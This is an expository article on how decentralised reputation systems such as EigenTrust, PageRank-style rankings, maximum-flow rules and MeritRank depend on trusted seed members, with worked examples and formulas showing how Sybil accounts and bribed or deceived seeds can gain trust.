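# Starting trust in decentralised reputation systems: seed sets and the bribery of their members

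## Why a reputation network starts from a few trusted members

A reputation system turns members' past behaviour, and their opinions of one another, into scores that members use to decide whom to trust. Online marketplaces, file-sharing networks and blockchain-based organisations rely on such systems. On eBay, one company stores the ratings and can close accounts. A decentralised system has no such company. Its members' computers keep the records and calculate the scores, and usually anyone can join.

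Many decentralised systems start with a few members whom the designers assume to be trustworthy. These members are usually called seeds, and together they form the system's seed set. Everyone else's standing depends on chains of endorsements that start from the seeds. An endorsement is any recorded statement or act by which one member passes trust to another. This structure keeps out large numbers of fake accounts, but it also makes the seeds an obvious target for cheats, because a seed that takes money for its endorsements can pass trust to whomever the payer likes.

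### Free accounts and empty records

A new reputation network has a cold-start problem. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) describes this problem in online organisations that base voting power on signed endorsements. The first participants have nobody to vouch for them, and endorsements are worth little until there are many. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) compares it to a networking event where no two guests have met.

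In many open networks, unlike at a networking event, one person can appear as hundreds of participants. An identity is just a public key, a long number that any computer can generate in an instant, and Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, treats such identities as essentially free. Accounts that the same person secretly controls are called Sybil identities, and using them to distort a system is called a Sybil attack.

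Free accounts also rule out giving every newcomer the benefit of the doubt, which is the most natural answer to the cold-start problem. If a new account had a better score than a disgraced one, cheats would abandon their old accounts and open new ones, which is called whitewashing. Prost cites earlier work by Friedman and Resnick, which argues that when pseudonyms are easy to replace, honest newcomers have to earn their standing, and the network is worse off for distrusting them. So everybody starts with a score near zero, and the first trust has to come from another source.

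Suppose five honest people join a network and endorse one another after good dealings, so each can receive at most four endorsements. An attacker then opens twenty accounts and has each endorse the other nineteen, making 380 endorsements that a short script can produce in seconds. If the system ranks members by their number of endorsements, the fake accounts take the first twenty places with nineteen each. Requiring more endorsements does not help, because the attacker can open more accounts. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) reports that colluding accounts promoted one another in practice in the file-sharing network Maze. Web spammers have long used a similar method, building many bogus pages that all link to a single target.

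Giving more weight to endorsements from members who are themselves well endorsed is not enough to stop the attacker if every member starts with the same score. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, weights endorsements this way and, in its usual form, gives every page the same small amount of rank to begin with. The attacker in the example owns twenty of the twenty-five accounts, so the ring starts with 80 per cent of the total score and ends with exactly that share as long as no endorsement crosses between the two groups. Karma3 Labs, a company that computes rankings for online networks, states in *Seed Trust & Confidence*, part of its documentation, that a system without seeds gives each of its n members a starting share of 1/n, which is less resistant to Sybil identities.

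Suppose the designers now name Ana, one of the five honest members, as a seed, and the system counts only trust that reaches a member through a chain of endorsements starting with her. The other honest members still have scores, because Ana endorsed some of them and they endorsed the rest. The ring's score is zero, because all 380 of its endorsements come from inside the ring, and it would still be zero if the ring had twenty thousand accounts. To get a score, the attacker needs an attack edge, which is an endorsement from an honest member to an account the attacker controls. Attack edges are much harder to mass-produce than accounts, because each one requires an honest person to make a mistake or take a payment. Cheng and Friedman proved that no rule that treats all members alike is sybilproof, so a system needs some such starting point if extra identities are to bring no gain at all.

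### EigenTrust, step by step

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed the best-known rule of this kind for file-sharing networks, where malicious members were answering almost any request with decoy files. Their paper, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), calls members "peers" and seeds "pre-trusted peers".

The computation begins with local ratings. Each time peer i downloads a file from peer j, i records whether the file was satisfactory. The local rating is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones:

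s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

Left as they are, these numbers would be easy to abuse, because a malicious peer could claim a million perfect downloads from a friend. So Kamvar and colleagues turn each peer's ratings into shares. They replace negative ratings with zero and divide by the sum of what remains:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Here k runs over the peers that i might have rated. Each peer now has one unit of endorsement to divide, however active it was or claims to have been. The normalisation loses some information. A peer that has cheated i gets the same zero as a peer i has never met, and if i has dealt with only one supplier, that supplier receives i's entire unit even if it was mediocre.

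The last step combines everyone's shares, weighting each peer's opinions by that peer's own score:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

In this equation, t is the list of final scores, one for each peer, which add up to 1. C is the table of all the shares c_ij, with one row for each peer doing the rating. The raised T swaps rows and columns, so multiplying by Cᵀ adds up what each peer receives from the others. The list p is the starting trust, in which each of the |P| seeds has 1/|P| and everybody else has 0. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the restart probability.

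The name comes from picturing the equation as a person walking from peer to peer, choosing each next peer in proportion to the current peer's shares. At every step, the walker has a chance a of jumping back to a seed instead. A peer's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there in the long run.

In an example network of four members, Ana is the only seed, Ben is honest, and Mal and Mia are Sybil identities of one attacker. Each member divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to their ratings, which are good downloads minus bad ones, with negative results set to 0. Ana has had seven good downloads and one bad one from Ben, and one good and three bad from Mal, so Ben's rating is 6 and Mal's is 0, raised from −2. Ana's whole unit therefore goes to Ben. Ben has had three good downloads from Ana and one from Mal, so he gives 0.75 to Ana and 0.25 to Mal. Mal and Mia each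 report fifty good downloads from the other, but this gives each of them only the other's one unit.

Kamvar and colleagues do not fix a value for *a*. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives about 0.85 as the typical chance of continuing the walk in TrustRank, a closely related method for web pages, so *a* = 0.15 is a reasonable choice. The computation starts with all trust on Ana and applies the equations repeatedly until the values converge.

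| Member | Equation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (seed) | 0.85 × 0.75 × Ben + 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.327 |
| Ben | 0.85 × Ana | 0 | 0.850 | 0.128 | 0.588 | 0.278 |
| Mal | 0.85 × (0.25 × Ben + Mia) | 0 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.027 | 0.213 |
| Mia | 0.85 × Mal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

Substitution also gives the settled scores. Inserting Ben's equation turns Ana's into Ana = 0.541875 × Ana + 0.15, so Ana = 0.15 / 0.458125 = 0.327, and the other scores follow from hers.

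The two fake accounts together hold 39 per cent of the trust, a large share to gain from one good download. Once the walker steps from Ben to Mal, it can only move between Mal and Mia until a restart returns it to Ana. If Ben had not rated Mal, the fake accounts would have no trust. This four-member network is an extreme case because Ben holds nearly half of the honest members' trust; among hundreds of members, one misled peer would normally have much less to pass on. Because trust starts from the seed, the fake accounts' praise of each other is worthless until an honest member passes them some trust. After that, the restart only limits how much of it they can keep.

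### The three jobs of the seeds

The list p appears in three places in the algorithm. First, it supplies the starting values, as in the "Start" column of the table. Kamvar and colleagues found that starting from p generally makes the calculation settle faster when malicious peers are present. The starting values do not affect the result, because for any restart probability above zero the equation has only one solution, and the calculation reaches it from any starting point.

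The list p also supplies a row in the table for any peer that has rated nobody, or nobody favourably. The formula would divide by zero for such a peer, so EigenTrust uses p instead, which treats the peer as trusting the seeds. If Ben had never rated anyone, Ben's whole unit would go to Ana, the scores would settle at 0.54 for Ana and 0.46 for Ben, and the ring would get nothing. This rule matters most on the first day, when nobody has rated anybody and every row of the table equals p, as do the final scores. The seeds then hold all the trust in the network, and they lose it only as members form opinions of their own.

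The restart matters for security because it gives the walker a way out of closed rings. With a = 0, the walker would eventually step from Ben to Mal and never return, and the ring would end up with all the trust. With a = 0.15 but restarts spread evenly over all four accounts, the ring would hold 71 per cent, because half of the restarts would land inside it. Sending every restart to Ana reduces that to 39 per cent. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers "essential to this algorithm" because restarting from them provides this way out and guarantees that the calculation settles.

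A network with seeds still needs a way for newcomers to earn trust. A newcomer to EigenTrust has a score of zero and could never raise it if members downloaded only from peers with high scores. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a 10 per cent chance that a download comes from a peer with no trust. TrustGraph, a pilot network of grant-making experts that Hartnell and Battaglia describe, let newcomers without connections submit their credentials for the seeds' operators to review, and twelve people joined that way. This is a sensible way to admit honest strangers, but it also gives the operators a second kind of power, since they can decide directly who gets a first endorsement.

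Newer designs still start from a few trusted members. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft specification for software that scores members from records of their dealings, measures trust outwards from a set of seed nodes. One of its two methods replaces the random walk with a calculation of how much trust could flow through the network.

Everything above concerns global trust, where each member has one score that everybody sees. The same equation can compute personal trust, where members are scored from each user's point of view, if that user replaces the seed. Karma3 Labs' *Profile Ranking Algorithms* describes both kinds for the social network Farcaster. Personal trust needs no common seed set, but a user who knows nobody still faces the cold-start problem.

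### How designers choose seeds

Kamvar and colleagues chose a network's founders and early members as the seeds, or pre-trusted peers, for EigenTrust. They wrote that the people who design a network and the first to use it are "likely to have less motivation to destroy the network they built". They presented this as plausible but did not test it. They also warned that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious collective, since this "would compromise the quality of the algorithm", and suggested having very few seeds to reduce the danger. They said that how best to choose seeds was an interesting question outside the scope of their paper.

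One reason to have few seeds is that a small set is less likely to include a malicious member. If each candidate independently has a 2 per cent chance of being malicious, a set of three has about a 6 per cent chance of containing at least one bad seed, and a set of fifty has about a 64 per cent chance. But a bad seed can do more damage in the smaller set, because each of three seeds receives a third of all restarts, compared with a fiftieth in the larger set.

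Founders were also the practical choice of seed in other networks. The free-software community site Advogato, which opened in 1999, decided who counted as a member by following certifications outwards from a seed fixed in the site's code. Levien, who created the site, wrote in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004) that the fixed seed had caused no trouble in practice but remained "a concern". TrustGraph began with three named people and grew to 65 experts. Hartnell and Battaglia recommend that anyone copying it start with three to five seeds, which could also be established community members or respected organisations.

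A more demanding method is to have someone inspect the candidates. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) used this method in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* to separate honest websites from spam in a search engine's index of 31 million sites. Their program proposed a small number of candidates, a human expert examined each one, and only those the expert judged good became seeds. Fewer than 200 seeds were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web. A search engine company can pay an employee to do this work, but the members of a decentralised network first have to agree on who the expert is.

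Popularity is easier to establish than care in trusting others. For its global ranking of Farcaster profiles, Karma3 Labs started from more than 70 accounts of "influencers and VIPs" taken from a curated list, though developers could pick others. Fame is a reasonable sign that an account belongs to a real person, but a weaker sign that the person endorses others with care, which is what matters for blocking Sybil identities. Elsewhere, the company itself advises choosing seeds known to be prudent about whom they trust.

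Some systems choose where trust starts by calculation. PowerTrust, a successor to EigenTrust, looks for "power nodes", the few members who already have very high reputations, according to *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026). This cannot help on the first day, when no such members exist, and an attacker who can earn a high reputation can also become a power node. Open Source Observer, which ranks software projects for funding, gives starting trust to blockchain projects based on their transaction volume and to programming tools based on signals from the code-hosting site GitHub, such as stars, copies and published packages. This approach doesn't require anyone to name trustworthy people, but someone with enough money or fake accounts can manufacture transactions and stars.

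Institutions can also be a source of initial trust, because they are easy to identify and have something to lose. Prost's design for scientific publishing, which nobody has yet built, lets institutions vouch for new members alongside established individuals. It also proposes filling a fifth of the places in several parallel seed sets by lot. Drawing lots makes it harder to know in advance whom to corrupt, but it doesn't make the people drawn more honest.

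### Dishonest, bought or deceived

Whatever the method, a seed can end up endorsing an attacker's accounts, and it can get there by different routes.

A seed may have been dishonest from the start. The warning about malicious collectives addresses this case, and EigenTrust's argument about motive has some force here because few people build a network in order to wreck it. Inspection also helps, but only up to a point. Hoffman and colleagues describe attackers called traitors, who behave well to build a good reputation and then abuse it. A patient traitor among the early members would pass most checks on past conduct.

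A seed member who is honest at the start may be bought later. Bribery means paying a member to endorse, vote or rate as the payer wishes, and capture means gaining lasting control over a trusted member or position, whether by payment, pressure, infiltration or theft of keys. Inspecting members when the network starts cannot detect a bribe offered years later. The argument from motive is also much weaker against bribery, because a member can sell endorsements without wanting to destroy the network. A seed member could sell a few, expect the network to survive, and hope to sell more the next year, since its endorsements are worth buying only while others rely on the scores. Founders also lose interest or need money, and the 2003 paper's reasoning covers only their attitude to a network they had just built.

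Someone who wants to bribe seeds must also know who they are. Kamvar and colleagues pointed out that seeds could stay anonymous, since in the simple version of the algorithm only the seeds themselves need to know their starting trust, and in simulations they rarely had the highest scores. That version assumes that every peer honestly reports its own score. Later networks have often not kept their seeds secret. TrustGraph's seeds are publicly named, and Farcaster's came from a list that anyone could look up.

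Finally, an honest seed may be deceived. Gyöngyi and colleagues observed that creators of good web pages seldom link to spam but can be tricked into it. Spammers post links on a respectable site's unmoderated message board, or set up a "honey pot", a collection of useful documents with hidden links to spam, and wait for reputable sites to link to it. Levien gives the example of a forged email, apparently from a friend, that asks the victim for a certificate. Honesty doesn't protect a seed against these tricks, so a careless founder may be a worse choice than a suspicious member who joined later.

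Levien classifies attacks by how much control the attacker gains. In an edge attack, the attacker tricks a member into issuing one endorsement. In a node attack, the attacker takes over the member's power to endorse, for example by recording keystrokes to obtain the key that signs certificates, and can then issue any number of endorsements. A bribe can buy either one endorsement from a seed or control of the seed's account, and the two should have very different prices.

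In the equation for t, the same amount of trust flows from a seed to a bad account it endorses, whether the seed was corrupt, bribed or fooled. The remedies differ, however. Careful selection works against a seed that was dishonest from the start, better checking of the accounts it endorses protects a seed that might be deceived, and a seed that might be bought needs a reason to refuse. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* notes that many existing systems provide no such reason, because members who give misleading endorsements may suffer no significant consequences. Adding a penalty creates another problem, since a rule that punishes a seed whenever an account it endorsed turns out to be fraudulent will punish deceived seeds as well as bribed ones.

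## Proofs that open networks need someone trusted at the start

Several mathematical results show how far a network can reduce its reliance on seeds, any of which may turn out to be corrupt, bought or fooled. A network can do without a common seed set, but its calculations still have to start from somebody, and giving up the common set has drawbacks.

### Telling two strangers from one

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer can tell that two strangers on a network are different parties. His model makes defence easier by assuming that every honest member's message reaches all the others within a fixed time, and that nobody can jam the network or break standard cryptography. But it has no authority to vouch for identities, and no direct physical links between members, because a private cable would already identify the machine at the other end.

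Under these rules, two strangers can prove they are different only by doing something one of them could not do alone. A member might send each stranger a different puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute, and accept only those who answer within the minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests.

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with a hundred times that computer's power can pass as a hundred members.
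- If the tests take place at different times, one machine can pass them again and again under new names, without limit.
- Vouching does not help much. Suppose a newcomer needs three accepted members to vouch for it. An attacker with the power of four minimal computers can get three identities accepted, and those three can then vouch for any number of others.
- Even a minimal computer can cheat if honest members do not coordinate their tests. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it can show a different name to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

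A network without an authority would therefore need members with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same moment, and a rule requiring more vouchers than there are dishonest members. The four limits are theorems, but Douceur's further claim that no large network can meet these conditions is a judgement about real networks. It is a reasonable one, because members' computers range from phones to data centres.

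Douceur also observed that some networks implicitly depend on an authority. A storage system called CFS derived identities partly from internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the body that oversees the allocation of those addresses. An unrelated privacy change to the addressing system would have weakened CFS's defence. More than twenty years later, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the vulnerability of peer-to-peer networks to their lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

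Douceur's authority has a harder job than a seed because it must ensure that each party has exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that he gave no method for doing this. His result does not show that reputation systems need seeds, because a reputation system can tolerate any number of fake accounts as long as they gain nothing.

### Copying the whole network

The theorem that bears directly on seeds comes from Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. It concerns symmetric rules, which look only at the pattern of endorsements and ignore who the members are. If all the members swap names, their scores move with the names. In symbols, a rule F is symmetric if, for every network G and every relabelling π of its members,

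F(π(G), π(i)) = F(G, i)

The theorem states that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, apart from useless ones such as giving everybody the same score. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), distinguish two kinds of sybilproofness. A rule is value-sybilproof if extra identities cannot raise an attacker's score, and rank-sybilproof if they cannot improve the attacker's place in the ranking. The theorem is about rank-sybilproofness.

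The proof works by copying the network. Suppose Ana has the top score and Mal a lower one. Mal opens one new account for every member, including an Ana′ for Ana, and has the copies endorse one another exactly as the originals do. The network now consists of two identical halves. Swapping each member with its copy leaves the pattern of endorsements unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give Ana′ the same score as Ana. Mal now owns an account that ties with Ana, even though no honest member has endorsed any of the copies.

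Loiseau reports a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof even if the attacker can add only one account.

The proof does not apply to a rule with a named seed, because Ana is on the seed list and Ana′ is not. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) calls EigenTrust symmetric because its seeds stay the same for every query. This seems inconsistent with the definition, since swapping a seed's name with another member's changes the scores unless the seed list changes too. Traupman is right, however, that EigenTrust is not sybilproof. In the four-member example, adding the fake account Mia and a loop between Mia and Mal raises Mal's score from 0.089 to 0.213. Falling outside the proof is therefore necessary for a rule to be sybilproof, but not sufficient.

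### Maximum flow from one member

The maximum flow rule does better. It treats each endorsement as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust. One member is the source, and every other member's score is the largest flow that could reach them from the source.

Copying the network now achieves nothing, because no pipe leads from the source into the copy. Adding pipes between fake accounts helps little, because all flow to the attacker's accounts must first pass through honest members' endorsements of them. If those endorsements have a total width of 1, none of the attacker's accounts can score above 1. Maximum flow is therefore value-sybilproof.

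Maximum flow is not rank-sybilproof, as Loiseau notes, because an attacker can lower other people's scores. Suppose Ana is the source. She endorses Mal with 2 and Ben with 1, and Mal endorses Ben with 2, so Ben scores 3 and Mal scores 2. Mal then splits into two accounts. One keeps Ana's endorsement, and the other, which nobody endorses, endorses Ben. Nothing flows through the second account, so Ben's score drops to 1 and Mal, still at 2, ranks higher. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe maximum flow as safe in both senses, but they argue only that no fake account can rise above the attacker's own score, which doesn't rule out lowering someone else's.

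PathRank, which scores members by the shortest chain of endorsements from the source, passes both tests in Loiseau's account. Anyone whose shortest chain runs through Mal was already further from the source than Mal, so Mal can't move up the ranking by cutting the chain. But this safety can make the scores less useful. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) cites earlier work by Tang and colleagues, in which maximum flow and a shortest-path rule were worse than PageRank at telling good members from bad when nobody was cheating.

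### Everyone as their own seed

The argument for maximum flow does not require all users to have the same source. The source can always be Ana, which makes her a shared seed, or it can be whoever is asking, which makes each user their own seed and trust personal. Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out neither version, so it supports the need for a starting point but not for a common seed set.

Stokkink and colleagues reached a compatible result from a set of axioms for reputation earned through work. They found that a strictly attack-proof network, in which members take turns to work for one another, cannot start unless its designers relax a constraint. The designers could credit well-known identities with work at the outset, which amounts to seeding. They could also let members work in parallel, or allow work that nobody has yet consumed.

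A personal starting point does not by itself make a rule safe. Under maximum flow, Mal can open a hundred accounts behind a single endorsement of width 1, and each of them can score 1. Each score is within the limit, but if Mal can request downloads from every account, the total benefit is a hundred times as large. Stannat and colleagues proved that this total can grow without limit under any personal rule with three properties: it ignores unconnected accounts, it treats all members other than the viewer alike, and it does not lower one fake account's score when the attacker adds another beside it. They also proved that the total stays bounded if, among other conditions, accounts with the same endorser share a fixed amount of trust and trust fades along chains. Some honest members then get less credit than their work deserves.

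Another remedy is to stop attackers from raising their scores by keeping the random walk circling among their own accounts. Liu and colleagues analysed personalised hitting time, which scores a member by the chance that a walk starting from the user reaches that member before it ends, so what the walk does after arriving doesn't affect the score. In the four-member example, with an 0.85 chance of continuing at each step, Ana would give Mal 0.394 whether or not Mia exists. They proved that an attacker's best strategy under this rule is to withdraw all endorsements of others and create no fake accounts. Under the personal form of PageRank, the best strategy includes exactly one fake account linked both ways, like Mia. Their proof assumes that honest members endorse none of the fakes, and it concerns the score of the attacker's main account rather than the total over all accounts.

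### Relative Rank and RAW

Traupman had addressed the same loops nine years earlier. In a simulated marketplace, an attacker with fifty fake accounts more than doubled its EigenTrust score, partly because EigenTrust scores rise with the number of transactions and so reward experience as well as honesty. Traupman's Relative Rank compares each member's EigenTrust score with the best scores among members who have received equally many ratings. Praise from fake accounts then raises both a member's score and the standard it is compared with.

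In the simulation, this made fake accounts useless to ordinary members but not to seeds. A seed with 25 fake accounts could use each for about three frauds before its reputation ran out. Traupman had no proof that Relative Rank works in general and warned that its resistance might be an artefact of the simulation's settings.

RAW, which Traupman designed to replace the random walk underneath Relative Rank, has firmer support. Its walker may not return to a member before the next restart, so loops bring nothing. An attacker can still link to fake accounts that are dead ends, which makes the walker restart earlier and come back sooner. Traupman proved that this multiplies the attacker's expected RAW score by at most

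1 / (1 − c³)

where c is the chance of continuing at each step. For c = 0.85 the limit is about 2.6, and reaching it would take an extreme network in which a single seed endorses only the attacker.

RAW can also give personal scores. It calculates scores from many possible starting members in advance, and each user picks some of these members and averages the results. This still leaves opportunities for corruption, although Traupman concluded that it leaves none, because the market's operators choose which starting members to offer and an attacker can bribe the ones a particular user picks.

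### What personal trust costs

New users face the cold-start problem when trust is purely personal. They have endorsed nobody, so every other member scores zero for them, and they have no shared seeds to fall back on. They must either take risks with strangers or borrow somebody else's starting points. If most newcomers borrow the same starting points, those become a common seed set.

Personal trust scores also leave a network without a single ranking. This does little harm when users are choosing whom to download from, and can even help. Prost cites a study by Massa and Avesani of the review site Epinions, where a significant share of members were trusted by some and distrusted by others. A single global score hides that disagreement, although personal scores can create echo chambers. Christiano's *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016) presents a protocol whose guarantee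 holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a network. But a community that divides a grant budget or weights votes by reputation needs one set of scores that everybody accepts, and has to agree on whose point of view to use.

### The price of free pseudonyms

Newcomers also face a problem with how others see them, which neither shared seeds nor personal trust removes. Friedman and Resnick analysed it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). A simple game from Loiseau's slides shows how it arises. Members meet in random pairs each round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim gets −1.

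Suppose everyone starts in good standing and permanently loses it by cheating a member in good standing. With permanent identities, a member who cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Members therefore have no incentive to cheat as long as they value each round at least half as much as the one before. With free pseudonyms, a cheat can return under a new name and collect 2 every round instead of the 1 earned by honesty.

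An entry fee can stop whitewashing if it is larger than the gain from cheating. Distrust of newcomers has the same effect. If established members cheat every newcomer once, anyone who takes a new name gets −1 in that round instead of 1. This loss of 2 is enough to make whitewashing unprofitable under the same condition. But honest newcomers lose 2 as well, and the newcomer and the established member together earn 1 in that round instead of 2. This drop in their combined earnings is the social cost in the paper's title.

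According to Prost's summary, Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make pseudonyms free but impossible to replace, which standard cryptography can support. Cryptography can hide which person holds which pseudonym, but Douceur's authority is still needed to make sure that nobody receives two.

### MeritRank and its three-way trade-off

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a "decentralized reputation trilemma". It argues that no reputation system can handle every kind of contribution, rely on no particular trusted party, and fully resist Sybil attacks all at once. It supports this with three kinds of system, each of which lacks one of these properties. Systems with score-keepers require members to trust them. Cryptographic proofs of work done suit only contributions that a computer can verify, such as storage. Ratings by other members can be manipulated with fake accounts.

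The trilemma is a conjecture, as Nasrulin and colleagues say, because three examples cannot rule out a fourth kind of system. Its truth also depends on what counts as full resistance. PathRank calculated from each user's own position accepts any kind of rating, needs no common trusted party and is sybilproof in Cheng and Friedman's sense, so by that standard it appears to have all three properties. It fails a stricter standard that lets the attacker add up the scores of many fake accounts. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2023) provides the kind of formal definitions that a more rigorous treatment requires, covering both a ranking's resistance to spam and the distortion that the defence causes.

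MeritRank's practical proposal does not depend on the conjecture. It assumes that fake accounts will exist and limits their total gain to a fixed multiple of the reputation the attacker earned honestly, however many accounts there are. Like EigenTrust, it divides each member's endorsements into shares, so extra accounts side by side must split the same amount. It also ends each random walk with probability α at every step, which limits the gain from long chains of fakes. Under hitting time, the accounts in such a chain can together score at most (1 − α)/α times the attacker's own score, or 1.5 times for α = 0.4.

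A further penalty lowers the score of any member whom nearly all walks reach through the same intermediary, because walks would reach a cluster of fakes behind one attack edge in the same way. It also lowers the score of an honest newcomer with a single endorser, whom the algorithm cannot distinguish from a fake.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested the design on almost three years of activity by 2,057 people on the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. Making trust fade along chains limited the attacker's gain. The penalty for relying on a single intermediary reduced it further and distorted honest members' scores less. Discounting old ratings, which other systems do to keep scores current, made the attacks more profitable because an attacker can always supply fresh accounts.

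The test needed a single ranking for sharing out rewards, so the researchers added an artificial seed and linked it equally to the ten most reputable members. They also chose the attacker from these ten, so the attacker had a direct trust link from the seed. MeritRank limited what such an attacker could gain with fake accounts, but the limit is a multiple of the attacker's existing reputation, and a member with a direct link from the seed already has a lot of reputation.

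## How much trust one corrupted seed can pass on

A limit like MeritRank's offers little protection against a corrupted seed, because the rules give every seed a lot of trust from the start, without any other member having to grant it. In systems based on random walks, such as EigenTrust and PageRank, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate how much of this trust a corrupted seed can pass to an attacker.

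### One bought seed in a random-walk system

Suppose a seed s has trust t_s and gives a share β of its endorsements to accounts that an attacker controls. These accounts endorse only one another, no outside member except s endorses them, and none of them is a seed. Let M be their total trust.

Under the EigenTrust equation, members get trust from endorsements, scaled by 1 − a, and from restarts. The group gets no restarts. Its accounts pass all of M back into the group, and the seed adds βt_s, so

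M = (1 − a)(M + βt_s)

Collecting the terms in M gives

M = ((1 − a)/a) βt_s

For a = 0.15, the factor (1 − a)/a is about 5.67, which Levien gives as the average length of a PageRank walk. After each visit to the seed, the walker takes an average of 5.67 more steps before the next restart, and if β = 1, all of those steps land on the attacker's accounts.

The formula works for any member who endorses a closed group. In the four-member example, Ben had 0.278 of the trust and gave a quarter of his endorsements to Mal. The formula gives 5.67 × 0.25 × 0.278 = 0.39, which is the 39 per cent that the two fake accounts held.

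A seed differs from Ben because its trust has a floor. If there are m equal seeds, restarts alone give each of them a/m, even if nobody endorses it. Putting this minimum into the formula gives

M ≥ (1 − a)β/m

With a = 0.15, ten seeds and one of them completely bought (β = 1), the attacker gets at least 8.5 per cent of all trust. The formula does not include the number of members, so the result is the same for a network of a thousand people or a hundred million. The 8.5 per cent is a minimum because honest members usually endorse seeds too. If their endorsements double the bought seed's trust from 1.5 to 3 per cent, the attacker's share doubles to 17 per cent.

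One walk in ten starts at the bought seed, then stays among the attacker's accounts until the next restart. The seed and the group together therefore hold a tenth of all trust, 1.5 per cent for the seed and 8.5 per cent for the group. Levien's analysis of PageRank likewise implies that if only nine-tenths of the starting trust goes to good members, their total score falls to nine-tenths of what it would have been.

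By contrast, when β = 0 the formula gives zero, so even a million fake accounts get nothing without an outside endorsement. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) describes this contrast in TraceRank, a system that treats payments as endorsements. Payments from any number of addresses without a seed score add no reputation, while one payment from an address with a high seed score adds a meaningful amount.

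In a network with ten seeds and 10,000 ordinary members, the ordinary members share at most 85 per cent of the trust, or an average of no more than 0.0085 per cent each. The attacker could spread the purchased 8.5 per cent evenly over a thousand fake accounts, giving each the standing of an average honest member. Alternatively, the seed could endorse one account that exchanges endorsements with a single partner. That account would hold 4.6 per cent, about 540 times the average.

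Simulation results support this. Traupman, who called the power of seeds "an invitation for corruption", simulated a marketplace in which fake accounts created by seeds had, on average, nine times the EigenTrust score of those created by other members. Creating them lowered a seed's own score by only about 5 per cent.

A seed can also sell only a few endorsements, which is harder to notice. The table compares, for two values of the restart probability, a partial sale, a complete sale and the corruption of an ordinary member with average trust.

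| Corrupted member | Share of endorsements sold | Attacker's trust, a = 0.15 | Attacker's trust, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed of ten | 5% | at least 0.425% | at least 0.25% |
| One seed of ten | 100% | at least 8.5% | at least 5% |
| Three seeds of ten | 100% | at least 25.5% | at least 15% |
| One ordinary member of 10,000 | 100% | at most 0.048% | at most 0.005% |

Raising the restart probability from 0.15 to 0.5 cuts the damage from an ordinary member about tenfold, but cuts the damage from a seed by less than half. A higher restart probability shortens the walks. In *A comparison of two trust metrics*, Ruderman (2004) describes how shorter walks make PageRank harder to attack but also bring the scores closer to the starting distribution. A designer worried about careless members will want a high restart probability, and will then depend more on the seeds.

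### How many keys an attacker needs

Some systems give no scores and simply accept or reject each account. The damage is then the number of false accounts that get in.

*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) studies networks whose users sign certificates to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person. The attacker wants users to accept a forgery, which links a false key to somebody's name. In the paper's model, d members have certified each key, and users set their standards so that they accept almost all genuine keys.

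They proved that no rule based only on the pattern of certificates can withstand the theft of d well-chosen keys. The attacker picks a key that most users accept, steals the keys of its d certifiers, blocks the genuine certificates and uses the stolen keys to certify a forged key instead. The new pattern is identical to the old one except for the name at the end, so users who accepted the original key accept the forged one too. Cheng and Friedman's later proof about copied networks relies on the same idea.

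An attacker who tricks key owners needs more victims than one who steals their keys. In a node attack, the attacker can sign the forgery directly with stolen keys, but in an edge attack, a deceived owner only vouches for a false certifier. The forgery needs d certifiers, and each false certifier needs endorsements from d real members, so the attacker may have to deceive as many as d² people. Some victims can vouch for more than one false certifier, which reduces the number to αd², with α generally between 0.5 and 1. For d = 10 and α = 0.5, an attacker needs ten stolen keys or fifty deceived owners.

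Levien and Aiken designed a maximum flow rule that comes close to these limits. A user accepts a target if a flow of 1 can reach it, and most keys on the way can carry only 1/d. With d = 10, nine stolen keys can carry at most 0.9, which is too little. Keys close to the user can carry more, because a user who has endorsed only a few people would otherwise reject most genuine keys. A theft close to the user can therefore succeed. But few users are close to any given key, and by Levien and Aiken's formula, nine stolen keys in a network of 10,000 can fool at most 90 users.

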